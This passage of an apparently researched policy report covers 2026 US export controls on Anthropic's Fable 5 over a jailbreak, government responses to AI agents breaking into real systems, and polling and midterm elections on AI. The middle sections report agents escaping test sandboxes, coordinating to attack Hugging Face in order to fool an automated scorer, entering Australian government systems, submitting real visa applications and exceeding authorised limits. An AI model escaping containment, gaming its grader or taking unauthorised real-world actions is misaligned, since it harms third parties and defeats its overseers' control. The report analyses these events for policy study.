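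On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that partly lifted the controls. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were known and many of them defended important systems.

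The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic's own list of commitments went further. The company promised to give designated agencies earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, warn them promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn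 them into real attacks, and how easily others could discover them.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic's case became stronger after it studied the report and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said the jailbreak had only got Fable to answer probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution.

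The company was testing its own product, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion. She said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes her as concluding that it "should never have triggered an export control". Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's account of their opinion.

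The government had a reasonable argument, even if the report was weak. Officials had learned that a safeguard on a very capable model had failed in one place, and they couldn't know how quickly someone might find a worse failure. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case for stopping access first and judging the technical merits afterwards. Mowshowitz was scathing about the evidence but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked.

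Hoefer traces the dispute to two different standards. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. Anthropic was right by that standard, because GPT-5.5 was still on sale. Under the second, a government restricts any model with a sensitive capability, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The objection is that this would cover nearly every frontier model. But the second standard is much easier to apply, because officials don't have to know what every other model can do. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards it for that reason.

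### Security or leverage?

Many critics suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Hegseth celebrated the order on social media as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) mentions reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Cato Institute argued that if the administration really thought such restrictions lawful and necessary, it should have applied them to many more models. Anthropic was also vulnerable to pressure. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the company had recently filed to go public, and investors would worry about a government that could turn off its products.

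There is also good evidence of a real security concern. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which stood to lose money if the model went offline. Sacks says officials asked for a fix before they imposed controls, and Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. The government lifted the controls in stages as the safeguards improved. None of the published conditions concerned surveillance or autonomous weapons, the subjects of the Pentagon dispute.

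OpenAI's experience fits either reading. On 26 June the company released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, because officials had asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the same request, which counts against the idea that only Anthropic faced restrictions. Anthropic got an order rather than a request, but by most accounts it had refused, whereas OpenAI agreed. When OpenAI agreed, it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

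Most likely, officials were genuinely alarmed and the quarrel made them less patient. If technical risk had been the only issue, it should not have mattered whether Amodei or Brown spoke to them.

The motive matters for predicting what governments will do next. An administration concerned mainly with security would presumably restrain any company with a dangerous model, but one acting partly out of hostility to a company might leave an equally dangerous model alone if its developer was on good terms with the White House.

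### An old law and a new kind of export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The department can send one without consulting the public. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters about its sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

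The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order also covered Canadians and Britons, and Mayer Brown finds no precedent for extending the regulation to foreigners everywhere.

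More fundamentally, using a chatbot may not count as an export at all. A foreign national inside the United States receives an export only if somebody "releases" technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. In official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software did not count as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

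The government could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay finds the argument weak, because export rules don't treat sharing finished software as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the software. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. He called the department's authority plausible before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter restricted the models as a whole, which makes that theory harder to apply.

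Anthropic did not sue over the order, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, did on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had ruled, so the judge may have nothing left to decide. Forecast International warned against assuming that the government would have lost, because courts give it a lot of leeway on national security.

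The experts disagreed more about how the government had used its power than about the power itself. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI regulation, said that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but through clear rules that apply to every company. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such rules. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what the department's new use of its authority meant for other AI companies.

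Opponents of regulation were harsher. R Street said the directive amounted to the mandatory clearance that Trump's order had just disclaimed, with even less process, and predicted that later governments would use the same tool against any company they found inconvenient. Kahn's *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026) and the Center for American Progress both concluded that this was licensing in practice. Lutnick came close to admitting it. He wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

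The Just Security analysis suggests why this could happen again. An administration that refuses to make general safety rules may have only one-off private orders to use when a model frightens it. If so, opposition to regulation makes intervention more arbitrary without preventing it.

### The five tests

The order came in time. It took effect three days after the release, and nobody had reported harm from either model. It could come in time only because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had released the weights for anyone to download, three days would have been too late.

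The order was also binding in practice. Anthropic, a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, obeyed within hours, though it thought the order was mistaken and many lawyers thought it was legally doubtful. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic couldn't realistically challenge the order even though it might well have won. If companies don't challenge such orders, the government can use this power for a long time without a judge ever approving it.

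The state's ability to carry out such an intervention is harder to assess. Sending the letter took almost no staff, and Anthropic did the remaining work. Deciding whether the letter was justified took technical judgement, and the published evidence suggests that officials acted before anyone in government had checked whether other models had the same capabilities. CAISI's expertise had a more visible influence on how the restrictions ended than on how they began.

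The order addressed the risk badly. Its text would have let American criminals who wanted to attack a hospital's computers keep using Fable. The order stopped them only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. Other models with the same disputed ability stayed on sale, while the organisations using Mythos to repair their systems lost access to it for two weeks.

The controls lasted 18 days. Ending them was not necessarily a failure, because a restriction should end once the developer has fixed the fault. But they were replaced by voluntary commitments. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Companies therefore have reason to keep their commitments for as long as they expect someone in his position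 to care whether they do.

The episode is strong evidence that a government hostile to regulation may still step in. The industry lobbied successfully against a voluntary review in May but could not prevent a compulsory shutdown in June. The security motive explains this change better than Barnett's account of steadily growing public concern. The episode is weaker evidence that such a government would act well, because the danger it responded to may have been minor.

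### Models that stay inside the company

The most worrying model might be one that a company never sells. Export law could partly cover such a model, and on firmer legal ground than it covered Fable's customers. Employees who work directly with a model's weights have the technology itself, so giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release, according to the Harvard essay. Mayer Brown says a broad reading of the June letter could require licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain a company's AI systems. The department could presumably also forbid a company from copying the weights to a data centre abroad.

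This would seriously restrict a laboratory that relies on foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warns that it might remove the people needed to fix a dangerous model. But it would not halt the work. The definition of a foreign person excludes green-card holders, so the company could continue with them and US citizens and move its other foreign staff to different projects.

Export controls are even harder to apply to a training run. If Americans train a model on American servers and no foreigner gets access to it, nothing has been exported, and the department would have nothing to license. The law is meant to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, but the risk of a model escaping its developer's control is no lower when only Americans have access to it.

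The government would also have to know that the model was dangerous. It learned about Fable's flaw because researchers at another company could use the model and their chief executive could call officials in Washington. If a model were still in training, the government would depend on the developer's employees or on whatever the company had agreed to show CAISI.

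## How governments responded when AI agents broke into real systems

The Commerce Department shut down Fable over an attack that nobody had carried out. That same summer, AI agents (models that work through long computer tasks with little supervision) broke into real organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. No injuries or large losses are known, so these incidents are the closest thing yet to a warning shot.

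### What the agents did

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, most intensely from 11 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research later counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on a board the agents had improvised, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI first thought the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, but METR and Redwood concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

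Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it didn't know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own, and it disclosed this a day later, calling the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

An OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems in June. It reached data at Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme, and entered three other systems, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the privacy consequences were minor and there was no sign that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data.

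Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, and Reuters reported a fourth case in September. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model practising on a copy of a US government form had found the real one on the State Department's website when the copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August, but the department processed none of them. A model also reported a fictitious killing to the Philadelphia police, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

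Even a government tester had trouble containing agents. On 4 August, UK AISI revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions involving real accounts and services during its cyber tests, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026).

### Questions from Congress

American politicians reacted quickly. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Within days of OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed the AI Kill Switch Act.

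The first formal inquiry came on 31 July from the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee. In a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they asked OpenAI for a briefing and expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened. They were also concerned that safeguards can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack.

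Fifteen state attorneys general questioned OpenAI too, according to CyberScoop. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, sent OpenAI a list of questions, and he later wrote again to complain that it hadn't answered important ones. An individual member of Congress cannot force a company to reply.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August made the company's conduct look worse. According to the follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar, agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI let the tests continue each time. Its training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

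Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI on 9 September. He sent the company 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October. Hawley accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue even though it knew its agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not determined what OpenAI knew, or when, because they mainly examined the week of 7 to 13 July. They also couldn't question the prototype, which Hawley said was involved in 95% of the attack activity.

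In a letter the same day, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of restricting the independent audit and making its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September, 52 days after the attack. No government is known to have tried to delay the release.

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. However, Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which would mean the disclosure didn't prompt it.

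### From "hoax" to "cop on the beat"

The White House was slower to change its position. In early August the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was still stressing that the administration had tried to keep Trump's June order from being regulatory. On 14 September Trump dismissed the need for guardrails, adding, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that companies could police themselves and slow down if they wanted to, according to Roll Call.

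Two weeks later, on 29 September, six companies signed the Accord. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the FTC's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, among its members.

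The Force's first case was the visa applications. In a statement reported on 9 October, it told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional". UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the reported statement named no sanctions and no way of checking compliance. A company could not have known from it what would happen if it refused.

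Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that at its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten practices for companies that train or test agents. One was the standards institute that houses CAISI, which the administration had renamed to include the words "Super Intelligence".

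The practices are voluntary but well aimed. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. This excludes cases where an agent follows a hacker's hidden instructions, so the definition focuses on loss of control and leaves out most misuse. It also covers harm outside computing, such as unauthorised payments. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find the gaps in their defences, and to start or resume a training run only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment. OpenAI's tests in June and July would have gone against this advice if the company's leaders had known about the alerts.

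By 17 October Clayton was saying that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks somebody. He used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). This was a real change from the talk of a "hoax" a month earlier, though Clayton also said he didn't want to hold developers back.

The Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so the deadline falls in the first half of February 2027. On 12 November it was still developing its reporting standards, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Force may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Mandatory reporting to the government and industry self-regulation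 are both still possible.

The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a plan to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI leadership, with a focus on misuse by foreign states and criminals. Neither a foreign state nor a criminal attacked Hugging Face, so the task force mostly addresses a different problem.

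### How long it took

The table shows the number of days from three dates to each response. These are the date the event ended, the date it was publicly disclosed and the earliest date by which officials are known to have heard about it. For Hugging Face, they are 13 July, 21 July and, for US officials, 23 July. For the EU, the last column assumes that officials learned of the event from OpenAI's announcement.

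| Case and government | Response | Date | Days from event | Days from disclosure | Days from official knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, US | First inquiry: House subcommittee letter | 31 July | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Hugging Face, US | First voluntary measure: the Accord | 29 September | 78 | 70 | 68 |
| Hugging Face, US | First binding federal rule | None by 4 December | More than 144 | More than 136 | More than 134 |
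| Hugging Face, EU | First inquiry: letters that ask about containment | 24 August | 42 | 34 | 34 |
| Hugging Face, EU | First questions about the incidents, by Virkkunen's date | 6 November | 116 | 108 | 108 |
| Hugging Face, EU | First order to change or restrict a model | None by 4 December | More than 144 | More than 136 | More than 136 |
| Visa forms, US | First demand: the Force's statement | 9 October | At least 39 from the last application | Under 10 | About two weeks at most |
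| Visa forms, US | First voluntary measure: the ten practices | 16 October | At least 46 from the last application | Under 17 | About three weeks at most |
| Services Australia, Australia | First binding measure | None known by 4 December | At least 157 | Unclear | About 80 |

Members of Congress sent a formal letter ten days after OpenAI's announcement, and the President had six chief executives sign a promise 70 days after it. But 144 days after the attack, the federal government had issued no binding rule on how companies contain their agents or report on them. The Commerce Department issued a binding AI rule in November, but it concerned Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres, not escaped agents. New York's 72-hour reporting rule will start in January, but the state's legislators agreed on it in 2025, before the attack.

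The Hugging Face attack was also one of several causes of the Accord, though the dates can make it look more important than it was. By late September an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, Amodei had called for a slower pace of development, and OpenAI had disclosed more trouble with its agents.

### Australia, Europe, Britain and China

Australia has gone furthest towards a new law. Albanese's government ordered an urgent review after learning of the Services Australia breach, accepted all 18 of its recommendations, and promised a new AI safety regulator. Several of the recommendations only ask the government to consider a change, so accepting them doesn't yet bind anyone. These include requiring companies to report incidents within a fixed time, and creating a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The Australian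 government may have proposed more than the US government did because it had no frontier developers of its own to protect and the agent had entered its own systems.

The EU already had a law, and its information requests are the closest thing to a binding response so far, because a company can be fined for a misleading answer. But The Next Web doubts that Europe's reporting rules cover the research prototype, which OpenAI never sold. If Hawley's figure is right, OpenAI might have no duty to report on the model that did almost all of the damage.

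Britain did less, although its own institute, UK AISI, had seen agents misbehave. The government still had no frontier AI bill when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. UK AISI did some good by being open about its own failed test, which gave other testers a warning.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. China confirmed the dialogue the next day. This was quick for rival powers, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A channel could keep one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it wouldn't stop the agent.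 Nobody has shown that the Hugging Face attack led to the agreement.

### The companies stopped themselves

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems. OpenAI then deactivated the research prototype, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access to it. It accepted that its research would slow while it tightened its controls.

Larger pauses followed. On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its newest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

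The pauses did not solve the problem. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around the internet restrictions in a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

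No government is known to have ordered any of these steps, but governments may have influenced them. By mid-August OpenAI had received letters from a House subcommittee, a congressman and 15 attorneys general, and Congress had a bill that would let officials shut models down. The company had also seen Anthropic lose Fable in June. A board that expected a summons to Congress would have good reason to pause first. The news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra became public the day before its chief executive went to the White House to sign the Accord.

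Most likely, the incidents caused the pauses, and political pressure made them easier to justify inside the company. The timing somewhat favors this simpler explanation. OpenAI's broadest pause came within days of a new escape rather than a new letter, and federal leaders were publicly telling companies that they could decide for themselves. A company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers also faces lawsuits and angry customers.

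Supporters and critics of self-policing can both cite this episode. Developers restrained themselves faster than any legislature could have, as Johnson said they should. But OpenAI also chose when to resume, and it released Astra between one pause and the next. Its handling of the warnings gives critics a strong example. It let its tests keep running after alerts on 27 June and 5 July, missed its own warnings for six weeks, and then stopped promptly once the matter was public.

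### Governments learned from the companies

In most of these cases, officials found out because a company told them, and a company may take a long time both to notice what its agents did and to report it. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and about a day to say so. It took at least a month to notice the June breach in Australia, which it learned of in August, and another two to six weeks to tell the government, in mid-September. According to RMF24, Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September, nearly four months or more after the first visa application, and reported them soon afterwards.

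A reporting law with a 72-hour deadline would have helped most in Australia. It would have made little difference in the visa application and Hugging Face cases, because the companies didn't know what had happened. Discovering incidents sooner requires better monitoring inside the company, or an outside inspector who can see the logs. Clayton's proposed reporting rules mainly address the delay between a company discovering an incident and reporting it.

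A duty to report smaller failures could have done more. If OpenAI had been required to tell officials on 26 May that agents had crossed its internet boundary, the officials would have had six weeks to act before the main attack began on 8 July. The October practices define near-misses as well as incidents, which gives officials the terms they need for such a duty. But officials might not have acted on a report. OpenAI's own engineers saw the early signs and carried on, and an official with less technical knowledge might easily have accepted the company's assurance that the problem was under control.

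Companies may also report less if every report could lead to an investigation. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by the software vendor Emergent, describes how the Force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Aviation regulators have long had a similar arrangement with pilots. Such arrangements give officials more information but limit their power to punish carelessness.

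### What the shock changed

Leicht feared that people would not recognise AI's role in a shock, or would respond to the wrong risk. Both fears were partly realised. Hugging Face knew within days that an autonomous agent had attacked it, though only OpenAI could identify whose agent it was. The Australian government learned what had happened only when OpenAI told it. The October practices deal directly with agents that escape human control, but the Justice Department's focus on foreign misuse is the sort of misdirected response Leicht expected.

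Kingdon's account explains this better. Everyone could see the problem, and bills to deal with it were ready. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had been working on it since before the attack, and they introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. But there was no agreement among the people who could pass it. The President opposed restrictions, the Speaker opposed a moratorium, and Senate leaders doubted that they had the votes. Different leaders might have passed a law after the same shock.

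Within months of an event that injured nobody, the US administration created a task force, published technical advice and began to consider compulsory reporting. Barnett can cite this response, while Soares and Yudkowsky can correctly reply that officials still left the companies to decide when a model was safe enough to train. The event moved the government towards demanding information and accountability after the fact, but hardly at all towards controlling what companies build.

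The security motive explains Trump's choice of officials better than it explains what they did. He gave the work to an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official, but they didn't restrict access to the models. The Commerce Department had restricted access to Anthropic's Fable three days after its release because of a disputed flaw, yet OpenAI kept selling a model that had taken part in a real attack. Favouritism may be one reason, since Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and OpenAI wasn't. Another possible reason is that an export order can't contain a model that escapes from its developer's own servers. OpenAI had also shut down the prototype that carried out most of the attack before officials could ask it to. It isn't clear from the record which reason mattered most.

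Five months is too short to conclude that no law will come. Even the 1938 drug law came about nine months after the first shipments of the elixir. On that schedule, a law responding to the Hugging Face incident would come in April 2027, after the Force has reported and the new Congress has sat for three months.

Enough time has passed to compare the speed of the response with the speed of the technology. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September the company's newest unreleased model was still exceeding its limits. If one of those agents had done irreversible harm, a recommendation due in February would have come too late.

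## Public opinion, elections and industry money

Most American voters already wanted AI development to slow down in July 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of the 1,001 voters YouGov surveyed preferred to slow it down, while 8% wanted to speed it up. Congress has passed no frontier safety law since then, so public support is evidently not enough by itself to produce one.

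### What people tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed US adults in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Just under half said so about competing with China, Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

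These figures were much the same before the summer's incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share saying "too quickly" at 63% in February, before Mythos and before any of the break-ins became public. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said too quickly.

In a longer series, Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and was 50% in 2025, even though models had improved greatly in those two years. The lack of a further rise counts somewhat against Barnett's expectation that concern would grow with capability, but the question doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

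Support for regulation is just as broad in other countries. The accounting firm KPMG found in early 2023 that 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary, and its 2025 survey of 47 countries found 70%. People were much less sure that their governments could regulate AI. In the 2023 survey, Axios reports, confidence that they could was 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain, compared with 86% in China, where people may hesitate to criticise the state to a pollster.

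### How wording inflates support

A question with only two answers produces a bigger majority than one with a middle option. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes a similar result from an Axios Harris poll. Neither report mentions an option to say the current pace was about right, which more than a quarter of AP-NORC's respondents chose.

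The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution and also commissioned the 2023 YouGov survey, went further in a June 2024 poll, describing the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose that approach. With this wording, few people would probably have chosen the alternative.

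| Poll | Date and sample | Choices offered | Cautious answer | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | July 2023, 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up | 72% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2024, 1,040 Americans | Keep dangerous tools from terrorists, or go as fast as possible | 75% in each party | Not reported |
| Axios Harris | Published May 2025 | Get it right even if slower, or move fast despite mistakes | 77% | 23% |
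| Fox News | Published December 2025, registered voters | Careful, or rapid to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Pew | February 2026, US adults | Too quickly, too slowly, about right, not sure | 63% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026, US adults | Too fast, too slow, about right | 64% | 8% |

Support is also lower when people are asked about a specific institution. In the 2023 YouGov survey, 72% wanted AI development to slow down, but only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it. Voters in the Fox poll also agreed on caution but disagreed about who should be in charge.

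People give up nothing by telling a pollster they want AI regulated, and their support may be sincere but have no effect on how they vote. David Byler, a pollster quoted in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025), said that most people don't work in AI and so "don't see any harm in regulating the industry." Many also haven't thought much about it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 53% of adults felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, about the same as a year earlier.

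### The November elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a better test, because candidates could win or lose over AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. According to Lau and colleagues, the party also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. Two of the gains were in Texas and Georgia, where the winners had campaigned partly on pausing data centre construction.

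In an NBC exit poll question about data centres, and possibly also AI, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, which gives the widely quoted total of 56%. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says voters were answering about both AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres. The difference is important in judging whether the election was a mandate to regulate frontier models.

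Voters can also name as many major factors as they like. In CBS's own exit poll, data centres were likewise a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But about nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living. When voters had to pick a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

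The exit polls don't support one investment analyst's comment to Reuters that the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Trump's approval rating was 38%, roughly six in ten voters said he was a factor in their House vote, and CBS News (2026) called the result "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". AI probably helped the Democrats slightly. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party and ideology, though a single survey can't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

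The local ballot measures are the strongest evidence, because voters were making rules. The Free Press Journal counts 41 measures on data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. They ranged from outright bans to advisory votes. Voters sided against the industry on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

### A mandate about what?

None of those measures limits what an AI model can do or how a company tests it. When people explained their opposition to data centres in their own words in the August survey, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry in general, and that includes people who don't particularly fear losing control of AI.

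Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to AP about its poll, said his first concern was his own job, and imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, and said he didn't know where that would land. Many voters may likewise worry about both their jobs and AI turning on people, but much more about their jobs, the nearer threat.

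Politicians have responded quickly to more immediate worries. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new data centre permits, but he still lost to a Democrat who said the pause existed "in name only". On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, had still not reached the House floor.

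So a newly elected Democrat could keep a promise about data centres without voting on frontier AI. Some winners promised more. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI Act, will enter the House. William Lawrence of Michigan campaigned against a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from the same state, wants to ban superintelligence.

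### Lobbyists and donors

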